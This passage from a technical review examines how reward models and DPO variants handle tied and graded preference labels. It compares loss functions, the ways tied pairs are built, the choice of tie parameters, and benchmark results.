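| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Oracle | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On held-out pairs, the differences were within the variation between runs. On RewardBench, adding a tie raised accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. Most of the benefit of graded labels in this experiment therefore came from including a tie.

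Even the benefit of the tie may depend on how the researchers drew the labels. Where the oracle probability was 0.65, a binary label picked the wrong winner 35% of the time, while a three-level label was a tie 70% of the time and otherwise picked the right winner. Human judges would still pick the wrong winner sometimes, even with a tie option. The gain was also much smaller when the researchers repeated the Llama experiment with a hinge loss, which stops widening the margin once it is large enough. RewardBench accuracy was 75.8% with binary labels, 76.2% with three levels and 76.6% with five.

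Another experiment fixed the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties, so every added tie replaced a clear pair. Llama's held-out accuracy rose from 92.2% without ties to 93.4% with 25% ties, and Gemma's rose from 93.6% without ties to 95.3% with 50% ties. RewardBench scores did not improve consistently, and both models scored slightly lower with 50% ties than with none. Models trained only on ties failed, as one would expect if all their rewards were nearly equal.

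The prediction loss changed far more than the accuracy. With 25% ties, the loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Without ties, the reward models had apparently learned margins that were much too wide. As in VideoReward, ties mainly affected the size of the margins and had less effect on which answer scored higher.

### A distribution of ratings for each answer

Grades can also describe single answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), which takes a prompt and one answer and predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. It needs no extra output layer because it uses the probabilities that the language model assigns to the nine digits as its next token, rescaled to add up to 1. The reward is the average rating, weighted by these probabilities.

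Training still uses pairs with a winner. If $p_w(i)$ and $p_l(j)$ are the predicted probabilities of the winner's and the loser's ratings, the loss is minus the logarithm of

$$P(s_w > s_l) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_w(i) \sum_{j<i} p_l(j)$$

which is the chance that the winner's rating is higher when the two ratings are drawn independently.

The inequality is strict, so equal ratings count as a failure. If the model spreads its probability evenly over all nine ratings for both answers, each answer wins with probability 4/9 and they tie with probability 1/9. If it puts all its probability on 7 for both, the tie probability is 1 and the loss is infinite. In general, the tie probability is $\sum_k p_w(k)\, p_l(k)$, and training pushes it toward zero. The loss could use this sum for tied pairs, but the paper has no such term.

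An optional extra stage uses a label of "good", "normal" or "bad" for each answer to steer the probability towards ratings 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. When both answers are good, one must still win within the top range. SoliReward, which used pass and fail labels, instead treated two passes as a tie.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 pairs. With the 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the OPRM loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on each benchmark. Using the most probable rating as the reward instead of the average lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because too many answers received the same score.

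The quality labels helped when they were accurate. For the general data, GPT-4o supplied the labels, with some corrections by hand, and the average over four benchmarks changed by −0.3 to +0.7 points. For 31,000 role-play examples, six human experts graded the answers, and the overall score was 63.5% for Bradley-Terry, 64.3% for OPRM and 65.4% for OPRM with quality labels. But a Bradley-Terry model that gave more weight to pairs with a larger gap in quality level reached 64.2%, so using the grades raised the score about as much as predicting a distribution did.

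### Fitted cut points or fixed values?

The two camps have criticised each other's methods. Liu, Pan and colleagues object that the Rao-Kupper model adds a parameter to tune, that a reward model need not predict ties, and that a five-level version would need two more parameters. A five-level version with symmetric cut points needs only one more, which Afsharrad and colleagues learn from the data. Soft targets also have adjustable values. For "slightly better", the ordinal-feedback paper suggests 0.75 to annotators and uses 0.8 in its own experiments.

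Afsharrad and colleagues object that such values are arbitrary, and that soft labels lack any model of how people choose grades. The complaint about arbitrary values is fair, but equally spaced soft labels do correspond to a complete probability model. It belongs to the same adjacent-categories family as Davidson's. With five grades, the probability of a label is proportional to

$$c_k\, e^{s_k d}, \qquad s_k = 1,\ \tfrac{3}{4},\ \tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{1}{4},\ 0$$

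where the constants $c_k$ set how often judges use each grade. In this model "slightly better" counts as exactly three quarters of a win. If the constants are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, the loss is the soft-target loss at a quarter of the margin, apart from a constant and a factor of 4. This extends the result for DPO-D at $\nu = 1$, which equals DPO with half-win labels at half the margin.

Using soft targets amounts to assuming that judges comparing two equally good answers call a tie 37.5% of the time, choose each slight preference 25% of the time, and choose each strong one 6.25% of the time. If real judges use the scale differently, fitted constants or cut points can adapt to them, unlike fixed soft targets. However, fitting makes training more delicate and requires a penalty whose strength the developer must choose.

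In the only direct comparison, fitted cut points did better than soft labels, which had the lowest averages in the table above. The result is inconclusive because each method had one run per setting and the soft labels followed a different scheme from the one Liu and Pan's group recommends. Neither paper compared training on the same human judgements with and without the intermediate grades, so nobody has measured what "slightly better" adds to a human-labelled tie.

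Soft targets are easier to justify when the number comes from a measurement. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three ways to get one from a language model acting as judge: asking it several times and averaging the verdicts, asking it for a numerical score, or reading off the probabilities of the possible verdicts. Averaging repeated verdicts directly estimates how often the judge prefers an answer, so nobody has to decide what number "slightly better" stands for.

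One version of *ResponseRank* uses the labels "slight" and "clear" only to rank pairs by strength of preference, without cut points or fixed values. It compares pairs only if the same annotator judged them, so it doesn't matter if one annotator says "clear" more readily than another.

There is less evidence on graded labels in DPO. Afsharrad and colleagues write out a version of DPO with learned cut points but leave testing it to future work. Khorasani and colleagues tested graded labels in DPO, using fixed margins and no ties. On two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts, their best version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.0% and 65.3% against ordinary DPO, with a reward model as judge. Its training also corrects for answer length and learns a separate scale for each prompt, so the result can't be attributed to the grades alone.

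## What counts as a tie, and how is the tie parameter set?

The tie-aware losses require tie labels as input, but researchers have used very different rules to decide which pairs get them. Researchers also have to choose the tie parameter, which sets the probability the model assigns to a tie between equally good answers.

### How the DPO studies made their tied pairs

Chen and colleagues knew of no large preference dataset with ties marked by annotators, so they built their own tied pairs. Guo and colleagues took their tied pairs from existing scores and votes.

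| Study and task | Which pairs are ties? |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, translation | the two of 32 sampled translations with the closest quality scores |
| Chen and colleagues, summaries | for each prompt, the pair with the smallest margin under an earlier DPO model |
| Chen and colleagues, translation (2025 version) | pairs that different quality metrics rank differently |
| Chen and colleagues, mathematics (2025 version) | a random pair of solutions to a problem, if all eight sampled solutions are correct |
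| Guo and colleagues, UltraFeedback | pairs with equal GPT-4 scores |
| Guo and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | pairs on which a visitor voted for a tie |

The first set of translation ties uses BLEURT, an automatic metric that scores a translation against a human reference. The best and worst of the 32 translations form the clear pair, and the two closest in score that are not identical form the tied pair. If the scores were scattered uniformly at random between the worst and the best, the closest two would differ by about 0.1% of that range on average. (Chen and colleagues' slides for the conference version mention 8 samples instead of 32, which would make it about 2%.) The dataset therefore contains only pairs with very large or very small score differences, which makes ties much easier to recognise than in ordinary preference data.

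Equal BLEURT scores also don't guarantee equal quality. Some of the models that Chen and colleagues trained produced long, repetitive translations that BLEURT failed to score as bad, so a good translation and a repetitive one could count as a tie. The design is also partly circular, because BLEURT scores determine the training pairs and are the main measure of the trained model. Many of the pairs with the closest scores may be nearly identical sentences. These are real ties, but a policy can learn little from them.

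The summaries come from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts in which people had picked a winner for every pair of summaries. Chen and colleagues trained a model with ordinary DPO on all the pairs, computed its reward margins on those same pairs, and relabelled the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie. Every prompt therefore has one tie, even if none of its pairs are close. This produced about 14,000 ties, or 15.3% of the data. A tie here means that DPO had not learned to separate the two summaries. They may be equally good, the human label may be wrong, or the difference may be hard for a small model to detect.

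It is also unclear whether "smallest" ignores the sign of the difference. The paper specifies the smallest absolute difference for translations but says only "minimal reward margin" for summaries. If the sign counted, the researchers selected the summary pairs on which the earlier model disagreed most strongly with the human label.

In the 2025 translation work, a pair counts as tied when the metrics disagree about the winner. The two translations need not be close on any one metric, since one may be much more fluent and the other much more accurate. The share of ties also depends on which metrics are used, because adding a metric can create disagreements but cannot remove any.

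The mathematics ties are the best justified. The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and a program can check that two solutions both reach the right final answer. The solutions may still differ in clarity, and one may reach that answer through a faulty step. Requiring eight correct solutions also means that all the ties come from problems the model already solves reliably, and that none consists of two wrong solutions.

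Guo and colleagues use a score that combines GPT-4's ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well an answer states its own confidence. Two answers can get the same score for different reasons, such as one being more helpful and the other more truthful. The number of exact ties also depends on how finely GPT-4 grades. If it used only whole numbers, many pairs that now differ by half a point would become ties. The researchers then drew training sets of 20,000 pairs and set the share of ties at 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%, so the tie rate in these sets doesn't show how often GPT-4's scores tie.

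An experimenter can avoid these problems by deciding in advance what makes an answer good. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about a conference paper, describes an experiment in which a model chooses between two hotels. A hotel's true value depends on features such as its rating, but not on others such as its street number. A tie is a pair of hotels with equal true value, and it is useful if they differ in the irrelevant features. The model is trained with ordinary DPO, and each tie is either given a random winner or entered twice, once with each option as the winner. According to the post, near-ties work almost as well as exact ones.

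### The reversal test

Chen and colleagues checked their summary ties by swapping the winner and the loser in every tied pair. If the summaries in these pairs are equally good, ordinary DPO should do about as well with the labels reversed. They trained Pythia-2.8B both ways at $\beta = 0.3$ and used PairRM, an automatic judge, to compare the two models' summaries with 256 human-written ones.

The model trained on the original labels won 150 comparisons (58.6%), and the model trained on reversed labels won 156 (60.9%). Each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so the results show no sign that the original direction was better.

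This suggests that the human labels on these pairs, taken together, had little value for the model. The pairs weren't necessarily all ties, because a set with half its labels right and half wrong could give the same result even if every pair had a clear winner. If the researchers did select the pairs with the most negative margins, reversing the labels would make them agree with what the earlier model had learned from the rest of the data, so a small gain would not be surprising.

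The test also lacks a control. Reversing the labels on 14,000 randomly chosen clear pairs would have shown whether a change of this size affects the win rate at all. At the same $\beta$, DPO trained without the tied pairs won 163 comparisons (63.7%), as one would expect if forcing a preference on a tied pair does slight harm whichever response is labeled as preferred. But the gap is again small compared with the noise, and all the runs used the same random seed.

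### What do people mean by a tie?

A person who calls a tie may mean that the answers are equally good, that both are bad, or that it is impossible to tell which is better. A dataset may also record a tie because several annotators disagreed. These cases have different implications for the reward margin.

Only a label of "equally good" directly implies a margin near zero. Two bad answers can differ widely in quality, which is why Lian and colleagues considered ties between two failed videos false. A judge who cannot tell which answer is better, perhaps because the subject is unfamiliar, gives little information about the margin. That is a good reason to leave such pairs out of training, as Christiano and colleagues did.

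A split between annotators may hide strong preferences in opposite directions. In the Rao-Kupper model, a two-to-two split still has the same effect on the rewards as two ties, because a tie has the same effect as one win for each answer. But the split and the ties have opposite effects on an estimate of the tie parameter, since four decisive votes are evidence that judges rarely call ties. It is therefore better to enter the votes separately, which is possible with datasets such as MultiPref that have four judgements per pair.

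The platform described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) has offered voters separate buttons for a tie and for two bad answers, a distinction that is lost if researchers merge the two. Guo and colleagues report a tie rate of 29.4% for a public collection of Arena votes, but call 17% the natural rate of the Arena data they trained on. They don't explain the difference, which may come from how ties were counted.

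Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied what draws mean in three Arena datasets of 24,000 to 106,000 votes each, where 30% to 40% of the votes were draws. Chatbot rating systems such as Elo normally treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong and move their ratings closer together. The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each outcome from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. Skipping the update after draws made the predictions 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though draws still counted among the outcomes to predict. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen updates made no difference.

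GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. How close the two models' ratings were hardly affected the chance of a draw, and only the 10% of votes with the largest rating gaps had slightly fewer draws. The hardest prompts didn't have significantly more draws, although one might expect them to if many draws meant that both models had failed.

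These results undermine the idea that a draw shows two models to be equal, but they are compatible with a draw showing that two answers are equal. If a strong and a weak model both correctly name the capital of France, for example, a visitor is right to call it a draw. DPO and reward models assign rewards to answers, so tie-aware training does not rely on the practice that Tang and colleagues criticise.

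### One threshold for all prompts

The finding about easy prompts has two possible explanations. Answers to these prompts may be closer in quality, which the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models can represent with smaller margins. Or visitors may call ties more readily on these prompts even when the answers differ by the same amount. Neither model could represent that, because both use one tie parameter for every prompt. Tang and colleagues compared the ratings of language models, not the quality of individual answers, so their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

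To see what goes wrong in the second case, suppose judges tie on 80% of equally good pairs for one kind of prompt and on 20% for another. A developer trains on both kinds with the parameters Chen and colleagues used, which assume a 50% tie rate for such pairs. The table below shows the margins that the tie model, and Bradley-Terry with ties dropped, would learn from many judgements of a pair with a true margin of 1.

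| Judges | Ties among equally good pairs | Tie model assuming 50% | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 80% | 0.44 | 1.78 |
| Rao-Kupper | 20% | 1.46 | 1.19 |
| Davidson | 80% | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Davidson | 20% | 1.59 | 1.00 |

With a shared tie parameter, identical differences in quality produce learned margins that differ by a factor of more than three. Dropping the ties distorts the margins much less. In DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 0.44 multiplies the ratio of the better answer's probability to the other's by about 80, and a margin of 1.46 multiplies it by about 2 million. The policy would therefore change far more on prompts where judges are decisive, even though the differences in quality are the same.

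Raising the threshold for comparisons that judges find hard to decide would also reduce the influence of uninformative ties. If equally good answers tie half the time, a Rao-Kupper tie at a margin of 2 pushes the margin towards zero with a weight of 0.67. If they tie 90% of the time, the weight is only 0.27, because a tie is then likely even between answers of somewhat different quality.

DPO's derivation allows the threshold to vary by prompt, because the unknown prompt term still cancels from the margin. Khorasani and colleagues use a small network to estimate a scale for each prompt. A similar network could estimate a threshold for each prompt if it had enough tied pairs on similar prompts to learn from.

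### Fixed values and how much they matter

Chen and colleagues report that $\nu = 3$ for Rao-Kupper and $\nu = 1$ for Davidson worked well without tuning, but they expect that tuning could improve the results.

Guo and colleagues chose their threshold by limiting the loss at the start of training to 1.0 for a clear pair and 1.5 for a tied pair. The margin is zero at that point, so the losses are $\log(1 + \nu)$ and $\log\frac{\nu+1}{\nu-1}$. To meet both limits, $\alpha$ must be between $0.45$ and $0.54$, and they chose 0.5, the middle of that range.

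This procedure has little to do with how judges behave. Part of the tied-pair loss is a constant that has no effect on training, so limiting its size serves no clear purpose. Guo and colleagues' other argument, that a large $\alpha$ makes gradients vanish, is wrong for clear pairs, because the weight on these pairs at the start of training is $\sigma(\alpha)$, which grows with $\alpha$.

They tested five thresholds with Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on test pairs that have a clear winner.

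| $\alpha$ | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Arena, no ties | Arena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.20% | 76.40% | 76.80% | 78.47% |
| 0.2 | 77.67% | 76.40% | 77.00% | 77.93% |
| 0.5 | 77.33% | 76.87% | 77.53% | 77.87% |
| 0.8 | diverged | 75.47% | 77.27% | 76.40% |
| 1.2 | diverged | 75.33% | diverged | diverged |

The paper concludes that results are relatively insensitive to $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.8. This is fair up to 0.5, where the differences in accuracy are smaller than the standard error of about 1 point for test sets of 1,500 pairs. But one of the four runs failed at 0.8, and three failed at 1.2.

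The formulas show why small changes in $\alpha$ matter little. Near a margin of zero, the pull of a tied pair is proportional to $2\nu/(1+\nu)^2$, which falls only from 0.50 to 0.43 as $\alpha$ rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Over the same range, the initial weight on clear pairs rises from 0.52 to 0.69. The implied tie rate for equally good answers changes far more, from 5% to 38%. Therefore, even if accuracy barely changes with $\alpha$, that isn't evidence that any of these values describes the judges well.

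Some of the lower accuracy at $\alpha$ values of 0.8 and 1.2 may come from the scoring rule. Guo and colleagues count a test pair as correct only if a win for the better answer is the most probable of the three outcomes. A tie can be the most probable outcome only when $\nu$ is above 2, which means $\alpha$ is above 0.69. If the appendix uses the same rule, every pair that the policy ranks correctly counts as correct when $\alpha$ is 0.5, but the better answer must also lead by more than 0.28 when $\alpha$ is 0.8 and by more than 1.00 when $\alpha$ is 1.2.

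There is also some doubt about which threshold produced the published results. The paper says that TODO uses 0.5, but TODO's scores in the comparison with other methods on UltraFeedback and Arena data are identical to those for 0.1.

The effect of the threshold also depends on $\beta$. To reach a margin of $\alpha$, the policy must change the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities by $\alpha/\beta$. At Guo and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.01, a threshold of 1.2 requires a change of 120. Chen and colleagues' threshold is almost as high, at 1.10, but at their $\beta$ of 0.3 it requires a change of only 3.7. This may be why they could use it without trouble. A threshold that is safe at one $\beta$ may be unsafe at another.

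### Estimating the tie parameter from data

A simple check would have ruled out some of the fixed values. Ties are most common at a margin of zero, so no dataset can contain a larger share of ties than the model's rate for equally good answers. If the share of ties in the data is $t$, the Rao-Kupper parameter must therefore be at least

$$\nu \ge \frac{1 + t}{1 - t}$$

For the Arena collection with 29.4% ties, this gives 1.83. Guo and colleagues chose 1.65, which is too low for that collection and for their training sets with 30% ties. In Chen and colleagues' first translation datasets, half the pairs are ties. With $\nu = 3$, the model could reproduce that share only if all the pairs were equally good, but the other half are pairs of the best and worst translations.

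An actual estimate is easy if several judges compare each pair. Rearranging the identities for the two models gives

$$\nu_{\text{RK}} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{T}{W L}}, \qquad \nu_{\text{D}} = \frac{T}{2\sqrt{W L}}$$

The rewards do not appear in these formulas, so a developer could estimate $\nu$ before training. A few hundred pairs with many judgements each would probably be enough for one overall value. The same data would show whether $\nu$ differs between kinds of prompt. But most preference datasets have only one judgement per pair, and with those the developer has to estimate $\nu$ from the reward model or the policy.

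One option is to learn the tie parameter $\nu$ together with the rewards, by gradient descent on the same loss. In Davidson's model, a tied pair pushes $\log \nu$ up with weight $1 - T$ and a clear pair pushes it down with weight $T$, where $T$ is the model's tie probability for that pair. These pushes cancel when the tie probabilities add up to the number of ties in the data. If the data contain no ties, $\nu$ falls towards zero and the model approaches Bradley-Terry.

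Afsharrad and colleagues had the same difficulty with learned cut points. Without a penalty, rewards and thresholds can keep growing together. Suppose half the pairs are ties with a margin of 0, the other half are clear pairs with a margin of 2, and the Rao-Kupper threshold is 1. The average loss is 0.54. Doubling the margins and the threshold lowers it to 0.20, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.03.

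In DPO, larger margins mean a larger departure from the reference policy, so a learned threshold could weaken the control $\beta$ is supposed to provide. As the threshold grows, the gradient that moves tied pairs toward a zero margin also shrinks. Near a margin of zero, this gradient is less than a tenth as large at $\alpha = 4$ as at $\nu = 3$.

Human labels are less consistent than those in this example, and contradictory labels on similar pairs would normally keep the best threshold finite. But a large network can memorise a dataset that has one label per pair. Even without memorisation, ties built from the closest and most distant translations are close to the worst case.

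Fitting the threshold to separate data avoids much of this problem, because a network cannot memorise verdicts it never trained on. Tang and colleagues similarly used the first 5% of the votes to choose a cut-off for their rating systems, which predicted a draw whenever the two models' expected chances of winning differed by less than that cut-off. A developer using DPO could set aside some tied and clear pairs, refit $\nu$ on them from time to time, and hold it fixed in between. The set-aside sample could be small because $\nu$ is a single parameter.

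## How does the implicit reward behave on pairs the model has not seen?

A tie term in the loss pulls margins towards zero, but it acts directly only on training pairs. Chen and colleagues tested whether the effect carries over to new pairs, both clear preferences and ties. Guo and colleagues instead tested how often the implicit reward picks the better of two unequal answers.

### Margins on unseen translations

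Chen and colleagues ran their test on the Chinese-to-English translation models. They built 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs from a different set of source sentences, using the same BLEURT-based method as in training. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the margin at $\beta = 0.1$. The margin is the reward of the translation with the higher BLEURT score minus that of the other.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
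|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

DPO without ties is often confidently wrong about tied pairs. Its mean margin on these pairs is near zero, but the standard deviation of 13.2 shows that large positive and negative margins cancel out. At a margin of 13, the Bradley-Terry model gives one translation a 99.9998% chance of winning, although the two have nearly the same score. The training data for DPO without ties included no pairs labeled as equally good.

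Part of this spread may come from other problems with the model, because at $\beta = 0.1$ this version of DPO wrote translations about three times as long as the human references. But at $\beta = 0.5$, where its translations have a normal length, the standard deviation on tied pairs is still 9.4, compared with 1.4 for DPO-RK and 2.3 for DPO-D.

Even with ordinary DPO, adding the tied pairs and treating the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner reduces the standard deviation from 13.2 to 4.8, probably because the choice of winner is nearly arbitrary and the training updates from these pairs partly cancel. In a training run at $\beta = 0.7$, the average margin on the tied training pairs hardly rose, and the margins on clear pairs grew much less than they did without ties.

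That last effect matters because a model can bring tied margins closer to zero by shrinking all its margins. Dividing the mean margin on clear pairs by the standard deviation on tied pairs removes the effect of scale. The ratios below use the published means and standard deviations.

| Training | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
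| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| DPO-RK | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| DPO-D | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

By this measure, training on ties does not help ordinary DPO separate clear pairs from tied ones. DPO-RK and DPO-D separate them much better at every $\beta$.

This is good evidence for labelling ties as ties, but not for any particular tie model. DPO-D with $\nu = 1$ amounts to half-win labels at half the $\beta$, so its result at $\beta = 1.0$ is in effect a result for half-win labels at $\beta = 0.5$. Its ratio is 2.0, while DPO with a forced winner for each tie reaches 0.7 at the same $\beta$. The improvement comes from no longer picking a winner for tied pairs, which a developer can do without changing the preference model.

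### Telling wins from ties

Chen and colleagues also used the margins to classify the same pairs as clear or tied. They computed the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie from each margin and chose the most probable outcome. With their tie parameters, they classified a pair as tied when its margin was within 0.85 of zero under the Rao-Kupper rule, or within 1.39 under the Davidson rule. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these ranges correspond to win probabilities of 30% to 70% and 20% to 80%.

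The next table gives the accuracies at $\beta = 0.1$. Half the pairs are tied, so calling every pair a tie would score 50%.

| Training | Rule | Overall | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | Rao-Kupper | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | Rao-Kupper | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK | Rao-Kupper | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | Davidson | 65.3% | 84.4% | 46.3% |
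| DPO, clear and tied pairs | Davidson | 71.0% | 59.1% | 82.8% |
| DPO-D | Davidson | 73.8% | 79.6% | 67.9% |

Under the Rao-Kupper rule, DPO trained without ties correctly classifies most clear pairs but only a third of tied pairs. Training on ties makes accuracy on the two kinds of pairs more even, and DPO-RK and DPO-D each have the best overall accuracy under their own rule.

The accuracies on tied pairs also tell us more about the margins than the standard deviations do. DPO without ties gives 46.3% of tied pairs a preference probability between 20% and 80%, the range set by the Davidson cut-off, although Chen and colleagues write that it overwhelmingly gives them probabilities near 0 or 1. DPO with ties puts 82.8% of tied pairs in that range, even though its margins have a standard deviation of 4.8. A minority of very large margins must account for most of that spread.

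The test favours models trained with the same rule, because each rule applies a fixed cut-off to the margin. DPO-RK trains with $\nu = 3$, so its loss puts the margins on the scale that the Rao-Kupper cut-off assumes, while ordinary DPO's loss is not tied to that scale. Switching to the wider Davidson cut-off, without retraining, raises ordinary DPO's overall accuracy by 5.2 points if it was trained without ties and by 4.0 points if it was trained with them. DPO-D then leads DPO trained with ties by only 2.8 points, less than half of DPO-RK's 6.1-point lead under the Rao-Kupper rule.

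A fairer test would choose the best cut-off for each model on a separate set of pairs. The tie-aware models would probably keep some of their lead, since their margins distinguish the two kinds of pair better even after correcting for scale. All the models would probably be less accurate on ordinary pairs, many of which differ moderately in quality, than on these pairs of translations, which are either very close or very far apart in quality.

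Accuracy also falls as $\beta$ rises. DPO-RK's overall accuracy is 73.1% at $\beta = 0.1$, 64.2% at 0.5 and 58.5% at 1.0. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that keeping the policy close to the reference policy impedes preference ranking. But between the lowest and highest $\beta$, DPO-RK's accuracy on clear pairs falls only from 74.5% to 73.4%, while its accuracy on tied pairs falls from 71.7% to 43.5%.

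A simpler explanation is that the margin is proportional to $\beta$. If training happens to change the log ratio of the two translations' probabilities by 1, the margin changes by 0.1 at $\beta = 0.1$ but by 1.0 at $\beta = 1$, which is outside the Rao-Kupper cut-off. At $\beta = 1$, a small accidental change can therefore turn a predicted tie into a predicted win.

### Picking the better answer

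Guo and colleagues measured preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model ranks the better answer first. They used two test sets of 1,500 pairs each, one from UltraFeedback and one from Chatbot Arena. The UltraFeedback set contains no ties, so it can show whether learning from ties helps or harms the ranking of unequal answers, but not how the reward treats equally good ones. The results are for Mistral-7B.

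| Method | UltraFeedback, no ties in training | 20% ties | Arena, no ties in training | 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.40% | 75.00% | 77.47% | 76.33% |
| TODO | 77.20% | 76.40% | 76.80% | 78.47% |
| SimPO | 77.80% | 76.35% | 76.27% | 76.33% |
| KTO | 73.80% | 74.27% | 74.80% | 74.80% |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy and corrects for length. KTO learns from individual answers instead of pairs.

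Guo and colleagues emphasise that TODO beats the other methods when the training data include ties. On UltraFeedback, its lead over SimPO is 0.05 points, less than one test pair. A developer using DPO would normally drop the ties, so the more useful comparison is between TODO with ties and DPO without them. Both score 76.40% on UltraFeedback. On Arena data, TODO scores 78.47% and DPO 77.47%, a difference of 15 pairs out of 1,500, and each figure has a standard error of about 1 point.

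These TODO figures seem to come from the runs with a threshold of 0.1. If so, TODO with ties would be about half a point ahead of DPO without ties on both datasets at the stated threshold of 0.5. Either way, the test shows no clear gain in preference accuracy.

However, the design may understate the value of ties. Because the training sets were all the same size, TODO with 20% ties learned from 16,000 clear pairs, compared with 20,000 for DPO without ties. In practice, a developer would keep all the clear pairs and add the ties to them. Training DPO on the same 16,000 clear pairs would have shown how much the ties contribute.

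Results are similar on RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark built from other data. The table shows the average over its five categories for Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B.

| Ties in training | Mistral: DPO | TODO | Llama: DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.03% | 73.64% | 74.96% | 76.01% |
| 10% | 71.87% | 73.66% | 74.45% | 76.81% |
| 20% | 71.66% | 72.58% | 74.95% | 75.97% |
| 30% | 69.23% | 72.53% | 74.59% | 75.45% |

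TODO beats DPO in all eight comparisons, but it does so even without ties, when the two methods differ only in TODO's fixed offset on clear pairs. Adding ties changes TODO's score by between −1.1 and +0.8 points.

TODO's advantage also comes largely from one category, pairs from earlier preference datasets. TODO leads there by 10.6 to 11.8 points with Mistral and by 4.9 to 7.5 points with Llama. On the average of the other four categories, TODO and DPO each win four of the eight comparisons. It is unclear why the offset helps so much on that category.

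Guo and colleagues also tracked the reward margins during training. With both DPO and TODO, the margins grew more slowly as the share of ties increased, and this effect was larger with TODO, as expected from the gradients. If the curves average over all training pairs, some of the slowdown occurs simply because tied pairs with margins near zero lower the average.

### Do equally good answers get similar scores?

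The Ties part of *RewardBench 2* tests this on text, with 102 prompts such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. The score depends on how well a model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones and how close together its rewards for the correct ones are. The table gives some results from the benchmark's paper.

| Model | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | 90.6 | 80.5 |
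| Bradley-Terry model trained for the paper (Llama 3.1 70B) | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 4B) | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 |

LMUnit has the highest Ties score in the paper's list of top models, while Skywork-Reward-V2 with Llama 3.1 8B has the highest overall score. LMUnit and the two Claude models are language models acting as judges. When judges rate each answer from 1 to 10, they often give several answers the same rating. This coarse scale makes it easier to rate correct answers equally, but an incorrect answer may also get the same rating.

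The Bradley-Terry model scored 88.3, so a reward model can do well on this test without a tie outcome in its loss. The researchers trained many such models and found that the Ties score depends heavily on the starting model and the data. Among the best runs on the same combined data, a model built on the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 54.1, and one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 87.6. The Qwen version scored only 62.4 and 56.0 when trained on either half of that data alone. These differences are much larger than the few points that might be due to chance with 102 prompts.

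A useful test of tie-aware training would keep the starting model and the pairs with a clear preference fixed, and change only how ties are treated. No study seems to have done this with the Ties prompts. The same test could be applied to policies trained with DPO, DPO-RK or TODO, because their implicit rewards can score any set of answers to one prompt.

Newer papers add few comparable scores. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties prompts because they don't fit its evaluation method. *VERA* (2026) trains language models as judges. It has them select answers instead of scoring margins, and states that the results are not comparable with published Ties scores. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) gives only overall scores, the highest of which is 78.2.

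A high Ties score may also matter more for some uses than for others. In *RewardBench 2*, the Ties score was less closely related than most other parts of the benchmark to performance in best-of-16 selection, where a reward model picks one of 16 sampled answers. The researchers note that none of their downstream tasks directly tests the skill that Ties measures. A reward model can pick a correct answer without scoring all the correct ones equally, but in reinforcement learning a wide spread in those scores would reduce the variety of the policy's output.

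## Does training on ties keep the policy closer to the reference policy?

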